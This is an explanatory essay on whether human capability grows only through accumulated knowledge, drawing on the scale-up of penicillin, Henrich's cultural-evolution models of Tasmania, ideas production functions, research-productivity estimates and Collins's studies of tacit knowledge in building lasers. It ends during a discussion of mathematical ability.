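# Knowledge, Specialists and Polymaths: What Drives Human Capability and What Machine Intelligence Changes

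## The question and the terms it needs

For most of history, living standards hardly changed from one generation to the next. Income per person in Britain and Sweden rose and fell between the early fourteenth century and the start of the eighteenth, with almost no upward trend. Since the early nineteenth century, income per person in many industrialised countries has grown by nearly two per cent a year, enough to double within a working life. These figures are from the Nobel Prize background paper *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), which accompanied an economics prize for research on why growth now lasts.

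Rising income is only a proxy for rising capability, which is the range of things a society can bring about and how cheaply and reliably it can do so. A common explanation for this rise is that knowledge accumulated, because each generation kept most of what the last one had learned and added to it. How much this explains is disputed, since over the same centuries people also acquired better tools and more practical skill, and the population grew greatly. The dispute bears on whether people who go deep in one field or people who work in several are best at extending knowledge, and on how fast discovery could go once machines hold the knowledge of every field and can reason with it.

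### What it takes to cure an infection

On February 12, 1941, Albert Alexander, an Oxford policeman with abscesses in his face and lungs, became the first patient to receive the penicillin that a team at the city's university had purified. Within days he had made a remarkable recovery, but then the supply ran out and he died. The doctors knew what would cure him but could not make enough of it. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes what they had and still lacked.

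They had the theory that bacteria cause disease, and without it nobody would look for a substance that kills bacteria. In the nineteenth century the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why. The Nobel Prize paper suggests that people might have listened to him sooner if he had been able to. By 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming could look at a dish of bacteria with a clear ring around a patch of mould and guess that the mould had secreted something. His guess also depended on instruments. *Microbial Resistance Movements* points out that bacteriology had developed around the mass-produced microscopes of the nineteenth century.

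The recipes for making penicillin were incomplete. Norman Heatley, a biochemist at Oxford, had worked out how to extract it from the mould's broth into a solvent, amyl acetate, and then back into water, but growing enough mould was harder. In the summer of 1941, Heatley and Howard Florey, the head of the Oxford team, took the problem to a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Researchers there swapped one sugar for another and added corn-steep liquor, a waste product of corn milling, which raised the yield tenfold. They also found a strain that would grow submerged in a tank, where Oxford's strain produced barely any penicillin, and an even better one on a mouldy cantaloupe from a local market.

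Making penicillin also took labour, equipment and materials. Oxford grew its mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns, and paid a team of "penicillin girls" £2 a week to tend them. American producers used 10,000-gallon tanks, which needed sterile air, stirring, cooling and something to stop the foam. Building the tanks took steel, which required permission in wartime. The War Production Board, the agency that ran American war industry, looked at more than 175 companies, picked 21 and gave them priority for construction materials. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from twenty dollars in 1943 to under ten cents in 1949.

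Knowledge plainly made a good part of the difference between 1941 and 1945, because corn-steep liquor, the cantaloupe strain and the anti-foaming agent were all things people found out. The tanks, the steel and the women who looked after the bedpans are harder to classify.

### What counts as knowledge

The knowledge stock is everything a society knows about how the world works and how to do things, whether on paper or in people's heads. In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1999) defines knowledge of how the world works as the union of all beliefs about natural phenomena that might be useful in production, held in any living mind or storage device. A discovery adds a new item to this set, while learning copies an existing item to another mind or device without enlarging the set. The knowledge stock also includes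 Mokyr's second set, techniques, which are instructions for manipulating nature, like the recipes in a cookbook.

The same person doesn't need to have both sets. A plumber can fix a leak without knowing hydraulics, as long as someone once knew enough about water and pipes to devise the method. The theory doesn't have to be complete either. Pfizer opened a plant in Brooklyn to make penicillin in bulk in 1944, a year before chemists settled the structure of the molecule.

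An item can also be in the stock but out of reach. Mokyr uses the term "access cost" for what it takes to find out what somebody else already knows, and observes that knowledge with a high enough access cost might as well have vanished. Corn-steep liquor is a mild case. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *The Rescue of Penicillin*, agricultural researchers of the day were familiar with it, but medical researchers were not.

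Philosophers draw a similar distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. A person can know that a mould kills bacteria without knowing how to extract the active substance from the broth. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that these are different kinds of knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way the beginner could swim too. The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to do it. Philosophers who think know-how is a kind of factual knowledge reply that the swimmer grasps this fact in a practical way and the beginner does not. Critics find this "practical way" obscure, or suspect that it is just another name for know-how.

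Which camp is right matters little for the growth of capability, because both count being able to swim as knowledge. Whether the knowledge can be passed on in writing matters a great deal. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully put into words, and they usually pass it on by working together. Mokyr gives the example of the violinist Itzhak Perlman. Anyone can take violin lessons, but what Perlman does with a violin cannot be fully passed on and will be lost when he dies. Heatley may be a humbler example. He stayed in Peoria for months and then spent several more at the drug company Merck, where he introduced Oxford's method for measuring the strength of a batch. Some of this could have been explained in a letter, but the Americans evidently thought it worth having him there in person.

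### Who works at the frontier

The research frontier is the edge of what people know in a field, where researchers produce new results. For penicillin in the early 1930s, the frontier was purification. Fleming's assistants could prepare crude solutions, but neither they nor the biochemist Harold Raistrick could isolate the pure substance.

A specialist is a researcher who concentrates on one field. Andrew Moyer, who put the corn-steep liquor into the broth at Peoria, was the laboratory's expert on the nutrition of moulds, a very narrow field. A generalist works in several fields, at any depth. The historian Peter Burke describes one in *The polymath in the age of specialisation*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas. The Spanish monk Benito Jerónimo Feijóo filled nine volumes with essays on all sorts of subjects and kept up with discoveries in a number of fields, but made no serious original contribution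 to any of them.

A polymath is a generalist who has made original contributions at the frontier of several distinct fields. Thomas Young, active around 1800, trained as a doctor, came to think of light as waves partly through studying tides, and was making progress on Egyptian hieroglyphs when a more specialised scholar, Jean-François Champollion, overtook him. Burke's definition is looser and requires only mastery of several disciplines. The stricter one is more useful here, because reading in five fields and making discoveries in five fields may affect the growth of knowledge quite differently. Anyone with time and curiosity can read widely, but making discoveries in several fields gets harder as each field accumulates more for a newcomer to learn before contributing. Economists call this growing requirement the burden of knowledge. In return, breadth offers a better chance at recombination,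 which means making something new by joining existing ideas or methods that were separate. Moyer's broth was a small recombination that required a specialist in moulds to meet a team from a medical laboratory.

### The reduction thesis

The reduction thesis is the claim that growth in human capability consists of growth in the knowledge stock, either entirely (the strong form) or mostly (the weak form).

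The physicist David Deutsch comes closest to the strong form in *Constructor Theory* (2012), which aims to restate physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. Deutsch defines an entity's wealth as the set of transformations it could perform without creating new knowledge, which is very nearly capability as defined above. He argues that if a transformation breaks no law of nature, any obstacle to it must be local, a shortage of knowledge or of wealth. If the obstacle would remain whatever anyone came to know, a statement to that effect would itself be a law of nature, which contradicts the premise that the transformation breaks none. Deutsch adds that wealth "has always consisted fundamentally of knowledge". In an interview with the science writer John Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he went further and attributed all evils to a lack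 of knowledge.

Even if the argument is sound, it concerns what people could eventually do if they learned enough, not what they can do this year. Deutsch partly concedes this. He notes that the capacity of "relatively fixed installations" for harnessing natural resources has always limited wealth, and he expects this limit to more or less disappear only when machines can be programmed to build anything that can be built. Until then, a society may lack a 10,000-gallon tank even if it knows exactly how to make one.

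Mokyr holds something like the weak form. He argues that people today live better than medieval peasants did "primarily because we know more", and that there is little evidence they are any smarter. The word "primarily" allows for other causes. According to the Nobel Prize paper's summary of Mokyr's work, lasting growth began in Britain because the country had plenty of skilled artisans and engineers who could turn a design into a product, and growth also needed a society willing to let new methods ruin old trades. Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter had neither advantage and was never built.

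If everything counts as knowledge, the strong form of the thesis is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. An artisan's skill is reasonably called knowledge, but so broad a definition also makes a fermentation tank knowledge in the shape of steel, and an open society one that knows how to govern itself. The tank does embody a design, but fermenting anything requires the tank itself. The useful test is to hold knowledge roughly constant and see whether capability still varies.

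Britain and the United States in 1941 come close to such a test. Oxford had the world's best method for making penicillin, but Florey still had to cross the Atlantic because the war had absorbed the British chemical industry. *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics* (2011) is harsher, saying that British industry had "neither the will nor the competence" to scale up quickly. Competence is at least partly knowledge, but will and spare factories are not. The comparison is therefore evidence against the strong form but not against the weak form.

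A Dutch case supports the opposite view. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) describes how a yeast and spirits company in Delft made penicillin in milk bottles under German occupation. The company started with Fleming's 1929 article and a batch of moulds from a national collection, and later obtained a Swiss journal with details of the Allied results. With these few documents and a staff who already understood fermentation, it made considerable progress on very modest equipment, though it produced far less than an army would need.

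### The level of capability and the rate of discovery

The idea that knowledge explains progress raises two questions. The first, about levels, is whether what a society knows at a given time determines what it can do at that time. The second, about rates, is whether how fast knowledge grows depends only on what is already known. People often answer one and think they have answered both.

Two hypothetical islands have identical libraries of 100,000 recipes. What an island can do depends only on its recipes, so the two start with the same capability. One has ten researchers and the other has a thousand, and every researcher adds one new recipe a year. After ten years the first library holds 100,100 recipes and the second 110,000. An island's recipes determine its level of capability at any moment, but predicting the rate at which its library grows also requires knowing how many researchers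 it has.

Let K be the knowledge stock, C capability and L the number of researchers. The strong reduction thesis is that C = f(K), with the same f at every date. This leaves open whether the yearly addition to K depends on K alone or also on L and other things. On the islands, the yearly addition is L. Conversely, the yearly addition to K could depend on K alone while C depends on other things too, as in a society that learns only from what it already knows but has no steel to build with.

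Penicillin followed a similar course. Gaynes writes that nobody made progress in isolating the drug for a decade after Fleming published in 1929. A sample of the mould sat in storage at Oxford for much of that time. Then the biochemist Ernst Chain came across the article, Florey assembled a team, and by 1940 they were curing mice. Progress came when several capable people set to work on an article and a mould that were already available, though some of the speed also came from new knowledge. The success of the sulfa drugs in the mid-1930s had revived interest in drugs against bacteria, and the Oxford team purified its penicillin with a newly discovered technique.

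Economic growth theory separates the questions in much the same way. Its most basic proposition, as Mokyr recounts in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, is that output per person cannot keep rising without continual advances in technological knowledge. More recent models treat those advances as something an economy produces through research and investment in people and equipment, with the existing stock of knowledge as one input among several.

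Forecasts about machine intelligence depend on both answers, because a machine might supply knowledge, reasoning or labour. One that supplied knowledge would make what is already known easier to reach; in 1935 it could have told a medical laboratory about corn-steep liquor. One that supplied reasoning would have helped work out how to get an unstable compound out of a broth without destroying it, which everyone who tried before Oxford had failed to do. One that supplied labour would have tended the vessels and screened thousands of strains of mould. Whichever step stayed slow would then have become the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the others become. In 1942 that might well have been building the tanks. If existing knowledge settled both the level of capability and the rate of discovery, a machine that had absorbed every field would transform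 discovery more or less by itself. If the rate also depends on how many minds are at work, the effect would depend on how well the machines reason and how many of them people can afford to run. And if capability needs more than knowledge, even very rapid discoveries would not raise it until somebody built the plant.

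## How knowledge accumulates and raises capability

If people are no smarter than their medieval ancestors, the difference is that they have more knowledge to learn from others. The best case for the reduction thesis starts with that difference.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans can live in so many habitats because of cumulative culture, not because individuals are smart (summarised in Clarke and Heyes, 2016, *The swashbuckling anthropologist*). Cumulative culture is know-how that builds up over generations as people learn it from others, improve it and pass it on.

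### One arrow, many inventors

The hunters of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in fourteen steps. They used four kinds of wood, six other materials and seven tools, four of which they made only for this purpose. Henrich (2004) notes in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that small errors in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers greatly affected how well an arrow performed. Any one person is unlikely to have invented all of this.

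More plausibly, the arrow came from improvements that accumulated over generations. Somebody invented one piece of it, perhaps by tying a sharp splinter of bone to a stick, and others saw that it worked and copied it. Without writing, the group could retain the invention only if someone younger learned it before the last person who knew it died. Later somebody improved it, say by adding a barb, and the next learners copied the barbed version. Because each improvement started from the latest arrow and not from a bare stick, the arrow could eventually surpass anything one person could devise in a lifetime.

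Improvement can happen without much insight. Henrich argues that within a few generations, people find most of the changes that experience and common sense suggest. After that, progress comes largely from lucky mistakes and occasional experiments, which spread because learners pay attention to whoever is doing best. He told National Geographic that, at least for producing complex tools, "it's better to be social than smart". Neanderthals may have made simpler tools than modern humans because they lived in smaller, more scattered groups, regardless of how intelligent they were.

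This is a strong argument against the idea that capability grew because raw intelligence did. Intelligence still matters, since a chimpanzee raised among the arrow-makers would not learn to make their arrows.

### What Tasmania may have lost

If capability depends on retaining know-how, a society could lose capability even if its people stayed just as intelligent. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, over land that the rising sea flooded between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items, such as one-piece spears and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net.

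Some of the gap appears to come from loss. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich suspects that people also stopped making warm clothing, because wear marks suggest that they had used some of the bone tools to make it. Stone tools got slightly better over the same period.

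Henrich's explanation is that the flood left the Tasmanians with fewer people to learn from. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most fall short, but now and then somebody surpasses the teacher. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is:

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here z̄ is the average skill, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much copies vary, N is the number of learners who share know-how, and ε is a constant of about 0.577. Skills that are hard to copy have a large α. A large N helps because more attempts produce more lucky copies, and a large β helps because those copies exceed the typical one by more.

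Average skill rises only if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε). The threshold is about 620 people for a skill where α is seven times β, and about 1,670 for a harder one where α is eight times β. Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians were in a position to learn any given craft. In a population of that size, the easier skill would keep improving, while the harder one would decay until only a version simple enough to copy remained. This would explain how bone tools could vanish while stone tools improved.

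Henrich anticipated the objection that the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools, and compared them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived farther south in a similar climate and hunted similar animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn capes and bark canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. This fits the model, although a comparison of two places can't rule out other differences. The anthropologist Dwight Read argues instead, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), that the Tasmanians' tools were sufficient for their tasks, and that people more likely dropped skills because they changed how they got their food.

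The evidence of loss is also weaker than it first appears. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the bone point is the only artefact the Tasmanians definitely stopped making. Making one takes little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, though Henrich describes some of these craft as crude rafts that women had to swim alongside and pull. Even the loss of fishing, which Henrich considers perhaps the most striking, is uncertain. He acknowledges a suggestion that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals rather than from fishing.

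In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied to Vaesen at length but deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper, arguing that little in the theory depends on it. That may be true, but it leaves the theory's most famous example poorly supported.

The model itself holds up better. Vaesen and colleagues object that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, and that the link between population and skill disappears in simulations where everyone does so. Henrich had already considered learners who copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. The right-hand side of the equation is then multiplied by p, which slows change but leaves the threshold where it was unless p is zero. It probably isn't zero anywhere. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, report learning most skills from their parents, but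 boys learn elephant hunting from great hunters, and the crossbow reached the Aka too recently to be a family tradition. Read and Andersson (2019), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, also object that the model works only if some people reach implausibly high levels of skill.

### Do larger groups keep more know-how?

Experimenters can watch skills spread and disappear. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which the biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of two, four, eight or sixteen to play a fifteen-round computer game. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, which brought a higher reward but carried more risk of failure. They could see how well others in their group did and choose whom to learn from. In the larger groups, tools were less likely to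 deteriorate and more likely to improve. Small groups were much more likely to settle for arrowheads and permanently lose the ability to make the net.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex and colleagues (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a single player had an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads by the end. If players act independently, a pair then has a 36 per cent chance of including at least one net-maker, and a group of sixteen has a 97 per cent chance, even if its members are no more skilled. The results were consistent with this, as individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that larger groups are less likely to lose a skill, but weak evidence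 that their members become more skilled.

*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments on how the number of teachers affects skill. In one, beginners learned to use image-editing software from either one or five members of the previous generation of participants. Over ten generations, those with five teachers got steadily better, while those with one showed no improvement. The other experiment began with participants trained as experts in knot-tying. Skill declined over the generations in both conditions, but faster among people who had only one teacher.

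These experiments test a slightly different process from the one in Henrich's model. Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, point out that participants with several teachers could combine what they saw, whereas Henrich's learners copy one person. Recombination may account for some of the gains. More teachers don't always help, because learners also need the time and freedom to pick out what is good. When another team had people make paper aeroplanes after watching one, two or four predecessors, flight distances improved only in the groups with one. Participants with several predecessors had to watch each for a minute and a half, in random order, and could not concentrate on the best.

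Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that weighed population against at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Two found an effect of population, one among ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania and one among 45 small food-producing societies. The other six did not, and four of those found a link only with environmental risk. Henrich and colleagues object that some of the six use much the same data and that one contains no test. They also argue that a census is the wrong measure, because if neighbouring groups trade and talk, the population that shares know-how is much larger than any one group. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because hardly anyone has managed to measure that larger population.

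The experiments partly support the reduction thesis. Groups that lost know-how could do less, though their members were as able as before. But how much a group knew depended on how many people shared that knowledge, so population size matters even for keeping knowledge, let alone adding to it.

Writing and durable objects weaken this dependence. In Tonga, a weaving technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition died out after European contact. According to Henrich and colleagues, an old, tattered museum specimen made it possible to begin reconstructing the method. A recipe in a library is safer still, although the tacit part of the craft may be lost when its last practitioner dies.

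### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Once somebody has a good recipe, any number of people can follow it. This is central to the theory of growth that the economist Paul Romer set out in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). If one company puts its corn into a fermentation tank, no other company can use that corn or, for the moment, that tank. But all 21 American penicillin companies could use the idea of adding corn-steep liquor to their broth at the same time. Economists call tanks and corn rival, and ideas nonrival. Owners can still use patents or secrecy to keep others from using an idea, and the profit from doing so gives companies a reason to pay for research.

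Because ideas are nonrival, doubling both the quality of ideas and the amount of other inputs more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns. Suppose that output is Y = A × X, where A is the quality of the available ideas and X is a bundle of workers, machines and materials. A company can double output by building a second factory exactly like the first. This doubles X but leaves A unchanged, because the new factory can use the old recipe. If A doubles as well, output quadruples.

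Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. If a country's population doubles, it needs twice as many tanks to keep everyone supplied, but it doesn't need to discover penicillin again. Because an idea doesn't have to be made again for each user, ideas can keep raising income per person. More people can also mean more researchers, whose discoveries everyone then shares.

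Romer's argument supports the weak form of the reduction thesis more than the strong one. It explains why knowledge has such large effects, but in the formula above X multiplies A, so ideas produce nothing without X.

### Why growth did not peter out

Useful inventions appeared long before the Industrial Revolution without setting off lasting growth. Mokyr argues that this was because people often knew that a technique worked but had little idea why. He calls the knowledge of nature behind a technique its epistemic base. When the base is narrow, people can improve the technique only by trial and error, and they eventually run out of easy things to try. For example, around 1800 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert found that food kept if he sealed it in jars and heated them, but nobody knew how long or how hot to heat them until scientists understood what made food spoil.

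In the eighteenth century this began to change. Scientific societies, public lectures and technical encyclopaedias made it easier for craftsmen and manufacturers to learn what scientists had discovered. Mokyr calls this movement the Industrial Enlightenment. Early steam engines, for example, drew on the discovery that air has weight and exerts pressure. The engines then prompted physicists to study how heat does work, and the resulting theory helped engineers build better engines. Because practical and scientific knowledge kept advancing each other, the burst of invention continued when it might otherwise have ended, as earlier ones had.

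Mokyr's historical account is harder to test than a growth formula, and it fits some industries better than others. The early cotton-spinning machines, for example, owed little to science. The economic historian Robert Allen puts more emphasis on Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made it worth paying for machines that saved labour. The two accounts are compatible, since Allen's helps explain why people first built the machines in Britain, and Mokyr's helps explain why technology kept improving afterwards. If Mokyr is right, progress depends on how well a society connects theory with practice as well as on how much it knows.

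### How fast new ideas arrive

Economists often describe the rate of discovery with an ideas production function:

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

A is again the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is how much it grows per unit of time t. L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as the microscope did. If it is negative, new discoveries get harder because people have already made the easy ones. The constant θ (theta) covers everything else that affects researchers' productivity.

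In the simplest case, the two islands with identical libraries, each researcher added one recipe a year regardless of how many the island already had, so θ and λ were 1 and φ was 0.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of ideas, which is g:

g = θ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g, because A grows at g. Setting the two equal and solving for g gives the steady growth rate:

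g = λn / (1−φ)

This holds as long as φ is less than 1. If ideas grow faster than this rate, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and growth slows. If they grow more slowly, growth speeds up.

If λ = 1, φ = −2 and n = 3 per cent, the steady growth rate is 3 per cent divided by 3, or 1 per cent a year. The stock of ideas then doubles about every seventy years, and in the same time the number of researchers grows eightfold. All of those extra researchers are needed to keep growth at 1 per cent.

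If the number of researchers stopped growing, discovery would continue but slow down. With the same φ and an initial growth rate of 1 per cent, the next doubling of A would take about 233 years instead of seventy, and the one after that nearly 1,900.

Romer's own model had φ = 1, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth indefinitely, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of researchers in rich countries had increased several-fold since the middle of the century, but growth had not sped up. This is hard to reconcile with φ = 1, and many growth models have since used a lower value.

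Economists can't count ideas, so they usually infer A from the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. This measure therefore misses any discovery that teaches people something profound but doesn't raise output.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues try to estimate φ from data. They define research productivity as the growth rate of A, or of a measure such as crop yields, divided by the number of researchers working to raise it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

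The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But by the 2010s each doubling took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and research productivity in the field had fallen by about 7 per cent a year. It had also fallen in agriculture and medicine. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. One possible cause is the burden of knowledge. Another is that expanding research may draw in less able researchers, although changes in average ability are hard to measure.

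Researchers are not necessarily finding less than they used to, because Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and a percentage of a large stock is a large amount. Twenty doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip about a millionfold, while the number of researchers per doubling rose only eighteenfold, so each researcher was adding far more transistors than one in 1971. For chips, φ is therefore only a little below 1. For the whole economy it is much lower, around −2 if λ is 1, which is why the example above used that value.

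Bloom and colleagues present good evidence that existing knowledge alone does not keep discovery going at a constant pace. Growth held up because societies kept putting more people to work on research. Their results provide little evidence about whether the knowledge those people produced is what raised capability, which is the other half of the reduction thesis.

### Where American growth came from

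Jones takes up that other half in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the 1950s, and he divides this growth among its sources:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education and other improvements in workers' skills | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 |
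| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **2.0** |

Opening up the professions is one way to make better use of people. In 1960, 94 per cent of American doctors and lawyers were white men, so the country was wasting much talent. By 2010 the figure was 62 per cent.

The last two sources together are the contribution of new ideas. Jones calculates them from an ideas production function with λ/(1−φ) equal to one third, as in the worked example, so population growth of about 1 per cent a year adds about 0.3 percentage points to income growth. Population growth is the only source in the table that could continue indefinitely, because the share of people in work or research has a limit, and years of schooling most likely do too. If all the other sources stopped and the population kept growing at the same rate, income growth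 would eventually fall from 2 per cent a year to about 0.3 per cent.

New ideas thus account for half of American growth, which is not quite "most". Including education would bring the total to three quarters, but this is debatable because learning doesn't enlarge the stock of knowledge. Schooling does raise capability by spreading knowledge to more people, so a defender of the weak thesis could reasonably want to count it. The thesis would then be about how widely people share knowledge as well as how much of it exists.

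The table omits machines and buildings because Jones counts them as a separate source of growth only if they grow faster than output, and over this period they grew about as fast. Jones reasons that better ideas and better-trained workers make further investment worthwhile, and so credits them with the growth it brings. The more traditional method credits equipment with its own contribution. If equipment earns about a third of national income, as economists commonly assume, this method attributes a third of the growth to equipment, and the share attributed to new ideas falls from a half to a third. Both methods use the same data, but they differ over whether the credit for a fermentation tank goes to the people who worked out how to use it or to the people who paid for it and built it.

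## What accumulated knowledge leaves out

Growth accounting can't settle whether a fermentation tank is knowledge in another form. We can learn more by finding people who had all the published knowledge they needed for a task and seeing whether they could do it. If they couldn't, something else was missing, most likely practical skill, equipment, individual ability, or the number of people working and how they organised themselves.

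### Copying a laser from the published papers

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists depend on tacit knowledge, and he liked to illustrate it with riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. At half the speed, the same tilt requires a curve four times as tight. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off.

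The sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for the same thing in physics in *The TEA Set*. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser. An electric current energises the gas in such a laser. Higher gas pressure allows a more powerful beam but tends to make the current collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by sending the current across the tube instead of along it, in pulses too short for a spark to form. The device became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric".

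It made a good test because builders faced few other obstacles. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and much of it was standard in any laser laboratory. Someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one, and they often had to ask for more help when their first attempt failed. Collins later added that people couldn't learn to build the laser from an intermediary who had not built one. One British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

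Some of the knowledge they lacked was secret rather than tacit. A member of Origin said that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and several British laboratories, worried about competition, would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. In other cases, nobody knew which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, assumed that the machining had to be very precise, and found it impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shape roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked well. This information would have fitted in a sentence, and Collins estimates that sharing it would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

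After the secrets and the unnoticed details are set aside, the skill that people cannot write down remains. Collins doesn't measure how much of it there is. He also allows that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help, and two other laboratories, one British and one French, were at most six months behind Origin with a more advanced design.

One case suggests that accumulated knowledge can leave out a substantial amount. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating piece of it loses energy. Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat the measurement, succeeding in the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge of how to make the measurement.

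This evidence refutes the assumption that a society can do everything its written records describe. It is still consistent with the reduction thesis, because the knowledge stock includes people's unwritten knowledge and skills. But the total stock is too crude a measure of capability. Physicists as a group knew how to build a TEA laser in 1971, but whether a given laboratory could build one depended on whom its members had met. According to Taber's (2013) review of his later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins thinks an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a society as a whole rather than to any one person. If so, hiring a single expert might not be enough to transfer it.

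### Instruments

Physicists cared about sapphire because it was a candidate for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists lacked the means to check this prediction until 2015, when they first detected a wave using two instruments with arms four kilometres long.

The researcher Alexander Krauss examined several hundred major discoveries from across science, including those that won Nobel Prizes, and found that all of them required sophisticated methods or instruments. He argues that inventing a new method or tool is the main trigger of discoveries, more than a clever hypothesis or luck.

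The pattern is striking, but it can't show how much the tools contributed. Scientists who discover nothing also use microscopes, so a fair test would compare laboratories that got a new instrument early with similar ones that got it late. Krauss's category also combines ideas that anyone can copy, such as statistical techniques, with machines that somebody has to buy, such as centrifuges.

Machines seem to matter more in research than they used to, judging by spending. In American research, the use of equipment, materials and other non-labour inputs has grown much faster than the number of researchers. The usual ideas production function has no separate term for these inputs. Bloom and colleagues derive the number of researchers from research spending, so they in effect count an expensive microscope as several extra researchers. That is a reasonable way to count, but it hides the distinction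 between researchers and their equipment.

### Ability

Mathematics is a good field for studying the effect of ability because it needs little equipment and almost anyone with a university library can read the literature. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed 4,710 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contest gives teenagers six problems worth 42 points in total. Unlike research problems, each is known to have a solution, and competitors must find it quickly, without books or help.

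Even so, competitors with higher scores were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and they published more and received more citations. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the top ten departments. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), a later study of five science Olympiads, found that one in 56 mathematics gold medallists had won a major scientific prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of the California Institute of Technology, the most successful of the universities studied. It found only one prize won by a competitor from the chemistry Olympiad and none by competitors from the biology Olympiad. The biology contest began only in 1990, so many of its alumni are still young, but quick problem-solving may also matter less in fields that depend on long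 experiments.

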